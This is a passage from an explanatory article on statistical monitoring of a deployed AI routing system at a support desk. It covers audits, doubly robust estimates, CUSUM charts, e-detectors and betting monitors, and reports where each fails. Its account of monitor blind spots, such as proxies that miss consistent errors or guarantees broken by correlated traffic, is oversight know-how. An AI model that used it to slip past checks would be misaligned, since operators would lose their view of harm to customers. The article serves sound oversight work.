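| A higher cost of the current decision | 6% | 4% |

RADAR caught the harmful shift only slightly more often than the test for any change in the inputs did, so its main advantage over that test was that it did not flag the harmless shift. The test for a higher cost flagged neither shift.

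An error rate has the same weakness. If a much better assistant makes many escalations unnecessary, as in the earlier example, the error rate will stay the same or fall. The error rate can also rise while the routing is still the best available, for example if customers ask about a supplier outage and the staff know no more about it than the assistant. RADAR would ideally raise no alarm then, but the operators might still want one, because a 6% error rate may be unacceptable even if no change of cut-off would lower it.

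In Atlanta, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016. A conventional test for changes in the data exceeded its threshold at every check. The map the city adopted in 2019 reduced workload imbalance by 43%, so a better map was available by then. But nobody knows when the old map became inadequate, so it is unclear whether RADAR's alarm came at the right time. The result also depends on how well the researchers' formula describes the aims of the police. Zheng and colleagues warn that a lack of alarms is inconclusive, because there may have been too little data.

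### Missing outcomes

Zheng and colleagues could calculate from their data how any zone map would have performed. The support desk cannot do this for its routes, because it sees only the result of the route the router chose. Nobody learns how the assistant would have answered a request that went to the staff, or what a person would have done with one that went to the assistant. Often nobody checks the assistant's answer either. These missing outcomes are the main weakness in the argument for raising an alarm only when a routing change is harmful.

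The staff can identify the unnecessary escalations, but for the other 9,000 requests the operators may have only complaints to go by. If one in ten customers with an unacceptable answer complains, the operators will receive about 36 complaints a day at the baseline and 54 after the error rate rises to 6%. They could see the rise within a day or two, but it could also happen because the company has made its complaint form easier to find. Customers are also least likely to report the most convincing errors, because they do not realise that the answer is wrong.

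Public agencies face the same problem when they settle cases automatically. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for the roughly 300,000 Employment Insurance claims a year that may need recalculation. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the programme can close claims with no predicted change. In the worst case, the model predicts no change for a claimant who is owed more money. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but people who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask. Staff also manually check a random selection of the claims with no predicted change, but the assessment doesn't give the share they check.

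Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada automatically approves the eligibility of routine applicants for some permits. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that for visitor records an officer still does the security checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the automatic approval. The department also routinely checks whether the tool's results are consistent with full human review, but does not say whether it selects the cases at random.

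### Shadow audits

In a shadow audit, people or a second route process a random sample of live cases so operators can learn what the other routing choice would have produced. At the support desk, a person could read a random 1% of the requests sent to the assistant, or 90 a day, along with its answers. The desk could also let the assistant answer some escalated requests, without sending the answers to customers, to find out which it could have handled.

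If every request has an equal chance of being audited, the error rate among the audited answers is a fair estimate of the overall rate. Operators may prefer to audit risky requests more often, but then they have to correct for the uneven sampling. Inverse-probability weighting does this by giving each audited request a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. A request with a 5% chance counts as 20 requests, because about 19 similar ones were not audited. Suppose an operator audits 5% of the 1,000 unescalated requests closest to the cut-off and 0.5% of the other 8,000. Each error found in the first group then counts as 20 errors, and each error found in the second counts as 200.

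| Requests | Number | Audits | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cut-off | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| All others | 8,000 | 40 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 9,000 | 90 | – | 9 | 360 |

The estimated error rate is 360 out of 9,000, or 4%. Without the weights, it would seem to be 9 out of 90, or 10%.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the auditors had found no errors among the other 40 requests, the estimate would have been 1.8%, and with two errors it would have been 6.2%. The standard error of the daily estimate is about 2.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.1 points of a simple 1% sample. Concentrating audits on risky requests gives the operators more errors to learn from, but here it makes the measured error rate less precise. If some requests can never be audited, for example because of privacy rules, the operators cannot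 learn anything about them by weighting the audited ones.

Doubly robust estimation reduces the noise by adding a model that predicts the outcome of every case. The desk could have a language model judge all of the assistant's answers and use the human audits to correct the judge. When every request has the same chance of an audit, the formula is

error rate = judge's error rate on all answers + (human error rate − judge's error rate) on audited answers.

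Suppose the judge rejects 5% of the 63,000 answers in a week. In the 630 audits, it rejects 30 answers and the human auditors reject 25, including 21 that the judge also rejects. The correction is (25 − 30)/630, or −0.8 points, and the estimate is 4.2%. Its standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the audits alone. Without the judge, it would take almost twice as many audits to be as precise.

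The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the selection probabilities or the model's predictions are right. Operators who select the audits by lottery know the probabilities, so a poor judge does not bias the result, but it can make it noisier. If the judge's verdicts differed from the auditors' on 10% of answers, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the operators would do better to ignore the judge.

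Neither method corrects mistakes by the auditors. If they become stricter, the error rate will seem to rise although the answers are as good as before. The desk can check for this by occasionally giving them old cases and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones.

### How long audits take to reveal harm

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a sample of a given size can reliably detect. Solving the same formula for the sample size gives the number of audits needed to notice a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁:

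n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The factor 1.645 limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test for a rise, and the factor 0.842 gives the test a power of 80%. With these factors, detecting a rise from 4% to 6% requires about 680 audits, which take seven to eight days if the desk audits 1% of its unescalated requests.

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Audits needed | Days at 1% audited | Days at 5% audited |
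|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,560 | 28 | 6 |
| 6% | 680 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 8% | 190 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

In the 7.6 days it takes to detect the rise to 6%, about 1,400 more customers get an unacceptable answer than at the old rate. If each audit takes five minutes, auditing 1% of requests takes one full-time person, and auditing 5% takes five.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It treats the 4% baseline rate as exactly known. If the operators estimated that rate from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 1,470 audits. It also assumes a single test at the end of the period, but a desk that checks its results every day will have more false alarms.

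Rare but serious errors take even longer to detect. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, nine customers a day receive one, but auditing 90 random answers a day will catch one only about every 11 days.

Whether operators can measure harm in time depends on its size. Auditing 1% of unescalated requests would reveal a collapse within a day or two, but a rise of one percentage point would go undetected for a month. At a smaller service with 500 unescalated requests a day, a 1% audit would take more than four months to detect even a rise from 4% to 6%.

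### Monitoring with few labels

Several recent methods try to shorten the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from a model, using essentially the formula above. It adds a factor that sets how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, where zero means ignoring them. The monitor adjusts this factor according to how well the model's labels have matched the true ones. In the support desk's example, the best value would be about 0.7. The monitor raises an alarm when even a cautious, low estimate of the average error since monitoring began is above the baseline plus a tolerance.

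In the experiments, each time step provided one true label and 15 labels from a model. One test added more and more noise to the images a classifier had to recognise. In another, a small language model had to answer harder questions from step 200.

| Event | Images | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| True average error passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with both kinds of labels | About 760 | About 500 |
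| Alarm with true labels only | About 800 | About 530 |

The model-made labels helped, but most of the delay remained. In the language-model test, the alarm came about 220 steps after the limit was passed, compared with 250 for true labels alone. A better labelling model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reduced the delay further, and the alarm came at about step 450. The monitor's settings were fairly permissive, since by default the guarantee allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

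Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose the desk's error rate is 4% for 100 days and then jumps to 6%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average passes the 5% limit only after another 100 days. To detect a change late in a router's life sooner, the operators would need to average over recent cases only.

### Monitoring without labels

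Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, try to avoid the need for new labels by using a model's own uncertainty as a sign of error. They study models that keep adjusting themselves to incoming data. Suppose the support desk's assistant had high uncertainty on 6% of requests at the baseline, and half of those answers, 3% of the total, were right. If it now has high uncertainty on 12%, the monitor subtracts the 3% and gives a lower bound of 9% for the share of answers that are wrong.

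This conclusion holds only if the share of answers that are unsure but correct has not grown by more than the share that are confident but wrong. After a product launch, the assistant might be unsure about many new questions and still answer them correctly, which would cause a false alarm. If it answered them confidently but wrongly, the monitor would miss the harm. Schirmer and colleagues point out that operators cannot check this assumption without labels.

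The monitor worked well for severe changes. When Schirmer and colleagues added heavy noise to images, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps with every adaptation method they tried. It raised none on unchanged images, or on satellite pictures where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a model that had collapsed and put every image in the same class. But under heavy noise, the assumption failed throughout for a model that did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues left a better calibration for such models to future work. Most routers do not adapt. Zhang and colleagues later tried the method on a model that did not adapt, in the image test described above, and it never raised an alarm.

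### Routing with sparse audits

A third proposal, Lee and Wong's *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026), uses audits to keep the router itself up to date. The router sends a random fraction of requests to every available model, compares the results and regularly retrains itself on the most recent ones. Lee and Wong tested it only in a simulation with 4,800 requests and four kinds of model, in which traffic and model quality both changed at two points. The simulated service audited the first 400 requests and 28% of the rest.

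The router, which learned only from recent audits, achieved 97.6% of the value possible with perfect knowledge of the models. A router that learned from all past audits also reached 97.6%, and one that was never updated after the first 400 requests reached 96.9%. Updating therefore helped only slightly, and forgetting old data had no clear advantage overall. All three routers used 98.4% of the computing budget, so compute use could not distinguish the outdated router from the others.

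Lee and Wong say that the simulation does not show how large the gains would be with real language models. They propose a study on real data that would compare audit rates from 1% to 30% and test inverse-probability and doubly robust estimates, but they have not run it. They also leave the cost of audits out of the router's budget. Auditing 28% of the support desk's unescalated requests would mean 2,520 audits a day, which another model could do but people could not.

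### Proxies that miss the harm

Operators often monitor a proxy instead, such as the consistency or coherence of a model's answers, because it needs no labels. Şenol tested whether such measures warn of errors in long conversations. Small, now old language models had to track a changing situation, such as the stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns and answer a question at each one. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

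| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability (similar wording when asked again) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence (no contradictions between steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency (same answer when asked again) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Accuracy collapsed while coherence fell only slightly and stability rose. Consistency fell more than coherence, but slowly, and mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. Harder questions do not explain the collapse, because the model still answered about 65% of the questions correctly after turn 20 when Şenol gave it a correct summary of the situation at each turn instead of the whole conversation. The likely explanation is that a model that makes an early mistake can reason from it coherently and repeat it reliably.

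The tasks were arithmetic, and stronger models might not fail in this way. Şenol also did not test some other proxies, such as how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. But the result is a warning for the support desk, because an assistant that works from an outdated refund policy will give the same wrong answer every time, in consistent wording.

A language model that judges answers is also a proxy, and may accept the same wrong answer if it was given the same policy. Doubly robust estimation can still use its verdicts, because the random human audits measure how often the judge is wrong. Without those audits, the verdicts have the same weakness as Şenol's measures.

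### Why route shares are still worth monitoring

Route shares are available immediately and take almost no work to collect, though they do not measure harm. The support desk logs 10,000 routing decisions a day and can calculate the shares without waiting for anyone to judge those decisions. In the earlier example where twice as many requests needed a person, the share would have revealed the change on the first day. Random audits of 1% would have needed about 620 cases, or a week, to detect that missed escalations had doubled.

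Route counts can also reveal technical faults early, as they might have in Anthropic's misrouting incident. The table compares how quickly three kinds of monitor would usually react to four changes at the desk. The comparison uses the nightly probe set of 500 requests described earlier and a deterministic router.

| Change at the desk | Route share | Probe set | Audits of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many requests need a person, and the share rises to 15% | First day | No alarm | About a week |
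| More technical traffic hides an update that sends 500 technical requests a day to the assistant, which gets 200 wrong | No alarm | First night | About six days |
| The assistant gets worse, and its error rate rises from 4% to 6% | No alarm | No alarm | Seven to eight days |
| More customers ask questions that the router rightly escalates, and the share rises to 12% | First day | No alarm | No alarm |

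The last row supports alarming only on harm, because there the share raises an alarm although the routing is still good. But if the operators stopped monitoring shares, they would lose a week's warning in the first row. They would do better to keep the share as an early signal and require evidence of harm before a full re-evaluation. They also need to keep auditing when the share is steady and no probe changes route, because otherwise they would learn only from their customers that the assistant had got worse.

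## What a threshold promises when checks never stop

The support desk's monitors run for as long as the router is in use, but a significance level is the probability of a false alarm in a single check. If the operators test the route share every morning at the 5% level, and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, they should expect about 18 false alarms. Hourly checks at the same level would raise at least one false alarm on 71% of days. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap for anyone monitoring a deployed model, because a test repeated this way will eventually raise an alarm even if the model stays stable.

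A Bonferroni correction for 365 daily checks keeps the probability of any false alarm in that year below 5%. However, the share would have to move by about 1.2 percentage points in a day, instead of 0.6, to trigger an alarm, and the guarantee would last only one year.

### Three different guarantees

A threshold can be set to limit the false-alarm rate per check, to ensure at least a given average run length (the average time before a false alarm when nothing has changed), or to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. These guarantees mean different things for the person who has to respond to the alarms.

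| Guarantee | Example | What the person on call can expect |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per check | 1% for each daily check | Three or four needless alarms a year |
| Average run length | At least 100 days | An average wait of at least 100 days for a needless alarm |
| Lifetime false-alarm probability | At most 5% | Probably no needless alarm, however long the monitor runs |

If daily checks are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the average run length, or mean wait until the first false alarm, is 100 days. There is about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first ten days and a 37% chance of none in the first 100.

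An average run length also does not show whether false alarms are concentrated early. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a monitor that raises a false alarm with a probability of 10% at its first check and 0.9% at each later check. Its average run length is 100 checks, the same as for a monitor with a constant rate of 1%. If a shift of one standard deviation is already present at the start, the uneven monitor detects it at the first check 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the constant one. It is slower to detect later changes, with an average delay of 11.5 checks instead of 10.8. Operators who have just installed a new router may want the extra sensitivity at the first check, but it comes with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm at that check.

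A lifetime guarantee is the most comfortable for the person on call, but it makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a monitor reliably detected a rise in the escalation rate from 10% to 15% within 2,000 requests, no matter when the rise happened. Even at a steady 10%, a run of 2,000 requests has a tiny chance of containing as many escalations as it would at 15%, which would trigger a false alarm. If the monitor ran forever, this would eventually be certain to happen. A monitor with a lifetime guarantee therefore needs more evidence to raise an alarm the longer it has been running. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that such a monitor's detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens.

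Restarting the monitor restores its sensitivity but gives up the lifetime guarantee. If a monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and the desk restarts it every three months, that limit applies to each quarter separately, and the chance of at least one false alarm over five years can reach 64%.

### From Shewhart charts to CUSUM

Factories faced the same problem a century ago. In a 1931 book, Walter Shewhart described control charts, which plot a measurement from each batch of products and raise an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits. The desk's daily threshold of 90 escalations above or below 1,000 sets the limits of a Shewhart chart. Such a chart tests each point separately, so a slightly high count yesterday has no effect on today's result.

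In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a method that adds up the evidence from successive observations, and measured false alarms by the average run length. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how Lorden gave the problem its standard mathematical form in 1971. Lorden sought the method with the shortest worst-case delay among those with at least a given average run length. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) explains the worst-case delay as the longest average delay that can occur, whatever the data looked like before the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when the average run length is very long. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

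The advantage over a Shewhart chart is greatest for small, lasting changes. Suppose the desk's share rises from 10% to 10.2%. A daily check for increases, with an average run length of 100 days, would detect this after 20 days on average. A CUSUM with the same average run length, designed for a rise of this size, would take about ten days. Moustakides's result applies only if the operators know the distribution both before and after the change. Here they have a baseline for the desk's share, but have to choose which later share to look for.

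### A CUSUM for the support desk

Suppose the operators want to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. For each request, they compare how likely its route would be at the two shares. An escalation is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10%, so it counts as evidence of a rise. A request that goes to the assistant is slightly less likely at 15%, by a factor of 0.85/0.90, so it counts against a rise. CUSUM adds the logarithms of these ratios:

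- z = ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405 if the router escalates the request;
- z = ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057 if it does not.

After each request, the monitor updates the sum W by the rule

new W = max(0, old W + z),

and raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold. The table shows the first five requests on an imaginary morning.

| Request | Route | z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | −0.057 | 0 |
| 2 | Human | +0.405 | 0.405 |
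| 3 | Assistant | −0.057 | 0.348 |
| 4 | Human | +0.405 | 0.754 |
| 5 | Assistant | −0.057 | 0.697 |

At a share of 10%, z is −0.011 on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. At 15%, the average is +0.012 and W climbs. Without the floor at zero, the sum would drop by about 109 on every normal day. After 100 normal days, it would be so low that a rise to 15% would take about three months to trigger an alarm.

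A result of Lorden's implies that if operators set the threshold at the natural logarithm of some number of requests, the average run length is at least that number. The logarithm of 1,000,000 is 13.8, so a threshold of 13.8 guarantees an average run length of at least a million requests, or 100 days. If traffic doubled, a million requests would last 50 days, so operators who set their target in days need to adjust the threshold when traffic changes.

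After the share rises to 15%, W climbs by an average of 0.0122 per request, so it takes about 13.8/0.0122 ≈ 1,130 requests to reach the threshold, or under three hours at the desk's normal pace. Shin and colleagues give an upper bound on the average delay that also allows for randomness in the climb. For the desk, this bound is about 1,310 requests.

A CUSUM for a rise to 15% detects smaller changes poorly. The average z is negative until the share passes 12.4%, so at 11% W keeps returning to zero. Operators who also want to detect a rise to 11% need a second sum with weights for that share, and they need a third to detect a fall in escalations. Each additional sum can raise false alarms of its own.

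### Why longer run lengths are cheap and small changes are expensive

The average delay of a CUSUM designed for the right change is approximately

delay ≈ ln(guaranteed run length) / I,

where I is the average of z after the change. For a share that moves from b to s,

I = s ln(s/b) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

The table gives the delay in requests for three changes from the baseline of 10%.

| Guaranteed run length | Threshold | Rise to 15% | Rise to 12% | Rise to 11% |
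|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.2 | 750 | 4,400 | 17,100 |
| 10 days | 11.5 | 940 | 5,500 | 21,300 |
| 100 days | 13.8 | 1,130 | 6,600 | 25,600 |
| 1,000 days | 16.1 | 1,320 | 7,700 | 29,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 13.8 to 9.2 shortens the delay by only a third and guarantees just one day between false alarms. Making the guaranteed run length ten times as long adds about 190 requests, or less than half an hour, to the delay when the share rises to 15%.

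The delay grows so slowly because the evidence multiplies. W is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recent requests are at the new share than at the old one. If the share hasn't changed, the ratio has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching a million, and at most a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching ten million. Once the share has changed, the ratio grows exponentially, so going from a million to ten million takes the same number of requests as going from ten to a hundred.

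The size of the change matters much more. A rise to 11% takes 25,600 requests to detect, or about two and a half days, which is 23 times as long as a rise to 15%. For small changes, I is approximately (s − b)² / (2b(1 − b)), so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. The difference is squared because a smaller change produces fewer additional escalations, and each escalation is also weaker evidence of which share is the true one, since its probability is nearly the same under both.

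The guaranteed run lengths are minimums, and CUSUM's actual average run lengths are much longer. At a steady share of 10%, each climb from zero lasts about five requests on average, and only about one in 21 million reaches 13.8. The actual average run length is therefore around 110 million requests, or 30 years. With a threshold of 9.2, it is about 110 days. If the baseline share is exactly 10% and the requests are independent, the desk can use 9.2, get its 100 days, and detect the rise to 15% a third sooner than with 13.8.

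Shin and colleagues confirm that the guaranteed threshold can be very conservative for CUSUM, but warn that finding a tighter one is hard unless operators know the distribution before the change or have a large amount of representative history. A desk with several months of stable logs could simulate the CUSUM on them and choose the threshold from the results. A new desk is better off with the guaranteed threshold of 13.8 because it doesn't have enough logs to simulate on.

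### Monitoring as a series of bets

Newer methods give guarantees under weaker assumptions by treating the monitor as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the system has got worse. The odds are set so that the gambler cannot expect to make money while the system is acceptable. A large increase in wealth is therefore evidence that the system is no longer acceptable.

Suppose the desk audits 90 of the assistant's answers a day and will tolerate an error rate of up to 5%. Let z now be 1 if the auditor rejects an answer and 0 otherwise. Before each audit, the gambler chooses a stake λ, and after the audit the monitor multiplies the wealth by

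1 + λ(z − 0.05).

With a stake of 1, an unacceptable answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.95 and an acceptable one by 0.95. If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

In such a game, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. If a gambler who planned to stop at 20 had more than a 5% chance of getting there, their expected final wealth would be above 1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. The desk can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The operators may check after every audit, or stop and resume whenever they like, because the guarantee covers all times at once. Statisticians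 call such tests anytime-valid.

If the error rate is 10% from the first day, a stake of 1 takes about 150 audits to reach 20, which is less than two days. A stake of 0.2 or 2 would take roughly twice as long, because a small stake gains little from each error and a large one loses too much on the acceptable answers in between. The gambler may adjust the stake based on the results so far, but must set it before seeing the next result.

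A lifetime guarantee reduces sensitivity, most severely when a single series of bets is used, because it can lose nearly all its wealth during a long good period. Suppose the error rate is 4% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%. With a constant stake of 1, the wealth after the 9,000 audits in those first 100 days is about e^(−203), and it takes another 110 days to reach 20.

A gambler can reduce the loss by dividing the initial wealth among bets that start at different times. Farran gives the bet that starts at case number k an initial share of 1/(k(k + 1)), because these shares add up to 1. Later bets start with less money and have to grow more before they trigger an alarm. If the desk used this scheme for its route share, with a 5% lifetime guarantee and bets suited to a rise to 15%, a change after one day would take about 1,750 requests to detect, a change after 100 days 2,500, and a change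 after ten years about 3,100. The delay with this lifetime guarantee is roughly double that of the CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8, but it grows very slowly as the change comes later.

### E-detectors

Operators who can accept an occasional false alarm do not have to divide the money. They can give the gambler a new unit of wealth at every step, an idea that Shin and colleagues develop under the name e-detector. Let L be the multiplier from the latest bet. Shin and colleagues give two update rules:

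- CUSUM: new M = L × max(old M, 1);
- Shiryaev–Roberts: new M = L × (old M + 1).

In the CUSUM version, a gambler whose wealth has fallen below 1 starts again with 1. In the Shiryaev–Roberts version, a new gambler joins at every step with a wealth of 1, and M is the total wealth of all the gamblers. In either version, raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α.

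While nothing has changed, the gamblers cannot expect to make a profit, so their expected total wealth at the alarm is at most the expected amount they brought. They bring one unit per step, so that amount equals the average number of steps before the alarm. Their total wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the average number of steps must also be at least 1/α.

The CUSUM for the route share is a special case. Its weights of 0.405 and −0.057 are the natural logarithms of 1.5 and 0.944, the multipliers of a fair bet when the share is 10%. Its threshold of 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a wealth of one million.

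With the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts version has the same guarantee as CUSUM and never raises an alarm later. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it when operators know too little about the baseline to lower the CUSUM threshold. For the desk's rise to 15%, a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with a threshold of one million would raise an alarm about a third sooner than the CUSUM. If the thresholds are instead set to give both methods exactly the same average run length, CUSUM is still the best choice by Lorden's worst-case measure. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that Shiryaev–Roberts has a shorter average delay for changes that come after a long quiet period.

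E-detectors also make it easy to look for several changes at once, because the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. The desk can run one for a rise to 15% and one for a rise to 11%, average their values of M, and keep the threshold of one million. At worst, one of the two has to reach two million by itself to raise the alarm, which adds about 57 requests to the delay for a rise to 15% and 1,300 to the delay for a rise to 11%.

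E-detectors also rule out the concentration of early false alarms in Ramdas's example. Ramdas shows that with an e-detector, the probability of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t divided by the guaranteed run length. With a guarantee of 100 days, the risk is at most 1% on the first day and 10% in the first ten days. Ramdas also proves a converse, that any alarm rule satisfying a slightly more general form of this limit, in which the monitoring period may depend on the data, is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

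### How lifetime guarantees perform in tests

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, tested a betting monitor on models whose error rates rose over time. In one test, a classifier had to flag images from outside its training data, and the share of such images grew by five percentage points every 200 steps. In another, the first such images arrived suddenly and in large numbers. The remaining tests used satellite pictures that changed over the years and sensor data from a decaying ship turbine.

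The monitor had to raise an alarm when the error rate exceeded 10%, with at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Timans and colleagues ran it on many possible cut-offs for each model and repeated each test 50 times. For comparison, they also raised an alarm whenever the plain average of recent errors passed 10%. The table gives average delays in steps, with one new case per step.

| Test | Cases in the average | Delay, plain average | Delay, betting | Cut-offs with too many false alarms, plain average |
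|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise in unfamiliar images | All | 408 | 563 | 4% |
| Gradual rise in unfamiliar images | Last 50 | 77 | 349 | 71% |
| Sudden rise in unfamiliar images | Last 50 | 104 | 90 | 0% |
| Satellite pictures | Last 365 | 137 | 239 | 3% |
| Ship turbine | Last 50 | 146 | 394 | 9% |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these tests. It was usually slower than the plain average to detect a change, sometimes by a factor of four, but faster when the change was sudden and severe. The comparison understates the plain average's delay, because false alarms count as negative delays and lower the mean. However, the betting monitor was allowed false alarms in up to 10% of runs and raised none, so it was more cautious than it needed to be, and that caution caused some of its delay.

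The method requires the true outcome of every case it bets on, so at the desk it could run on audits but not on all 10,000 requests. The guarantee covers each cut-off separately, so it does not extend to operators' choice if they monitor 100 cut-offs and pick one that has not yet raised an alarm. For a constant stake, Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the time before the change, as in the example of the 9,000 good audits. In their experiments, they chose the stake from recent results and bet nothing while the average error was below the limit, which avoids most of the loss.

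Farran's PITMonitor checks for any change in how well a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes, and needs no baseline or error limit. For each case, it records where the outcome fell within the model's predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1, and ranks that number among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets that the ranks that have been common so far will stay common. It starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

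Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The strongest competitor was ADWIN, an older method that compares the earlier and later parts of a window of adjustable length. The table shows the average detection delays, measured in cases.

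| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, over 500 cases | 189 | 27 |
| Spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN was faster every time and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. But it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream, and the 2,500 cases in each test stream equal only six hours of traffic at the support desk. If ADWIN continued at that rate, the operators would get a false alarm about every four weeks. PITMonitor's risk of a false alarm comes mostly at the beginning, because the bets that start within the first 20 cases hold 95% of the money. PITMonitor's 3.8% may therefore be better than ADWIN's 0.9% for a service that will run for years, though Farran did not test such long streams.

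Some of the other methods did very badly. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams. Farran ran all competitors with their default settings, so this result doesn't show that the method is poor, only what happens when operators use a threshold that hasn't been fitted to their data.

Farran warns that PITMonitor may miss a change that follows a long stable period, and suggests resetting its memory periodically. The monitor learns what is normal from the stream itself, so after a change the new cases gradually become part of the reference and the signal fades. The longer the stable history, the longer the monitor keeps relying on the old pattern, and the signal may disappear before it raises an alarm. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when a model's probabilities become more accurate, so somebody has to check whether the model got better or worse.

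### What breaks the guarantees

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about normal traffic that a support desk can easily violate. The CUSUM weights assume that each request has a 10% chance of escalation whatever happened before it. If one customer's faulty script sends 35 requests in a row and the router escalates them all, those requests alone push W past 13.8. Ordinary sessions have a similar effect. With five requests per session and a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the CUSUM's actual average run length falls from about 30 years to a few days, far below the guaranteed 100 days. Counting only the first request of each session largely restores the run length.

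Betting methods do not automatically solve this problem. Timans and colleagues allow dependent data, but their guarantee requires the expected error to stay below the limit at every step, given everything that has happened so far. In the example with sessions, a request that follows an escalation in the same session has a 55% chance of escalation, so a bet with odds set for a 10% chance is no longer fair. Random audits cause less trouble, because a 1% sample rarely includes two requests from the same session. PITMonitor makes the stricter assumption that the cases before the change are independent and come from the same distribution.

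Weekly cycles can cause frequent false alarms. With the earlier cycle of 10.8% on weekdays and 8% at weekends, a CUSUM for a rise from 10% to 11% climbs by about 3.3 each weekday and, in most weeks, passes the threshold of 13.8 by Friday evening. It falls back to zero at the weekend and starts climbing again on Monday. The remedy is again to use a separate baseline for each type of day, this time to calculate the weights. The guarantee still holds because an e-detector only needs each bet to be fair when the gambler makes it, and the odds may change from day to day.

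Too little baseline data is harder to fix, because the error never averages out. If the desk estimates its normal share from a single day of 10,000 requests, the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true share may be 10.6% when the estimate is 10%. A CUSUM for a rise to 11% would then raise a false alarm after about eight days on average, and would do so again after a restart. A baseline of 300,000 requests reduces the standard error to about 0.05 points. The operators can then treat 10.1%, roughly the top of the plausible range, as the normal share. This protects the guarantee but increases the delay in detecting a rise to 11% from 25,600 requests to about 31,800.

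Operators can also decide in advance what they will tolerate instead of estimating a baseline. Shin and colleagues did this for the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose scores were too erratic for a reliable baseline. They defined poor form as an average margin of −1 point per game or worse, looked for an improvement to an average above +1, and assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, their e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

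The desk could likewise count any share up to 10.5% as normal. A rise to 15% would then take about 1,430 requests to detect instead of 1,130, but a rise to 11% would take about 105,000, or more than ten days.

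## Choosing the threshold from costs and base rates

An average run length of 100 days is a choice, and CUSUM theory does not show that it is right for the support desk. To judge a threshold, the operators need to know how often real changes happen, what a false alarm costs, and how much harm a change does before anyone notices it.

### How many alarms are real

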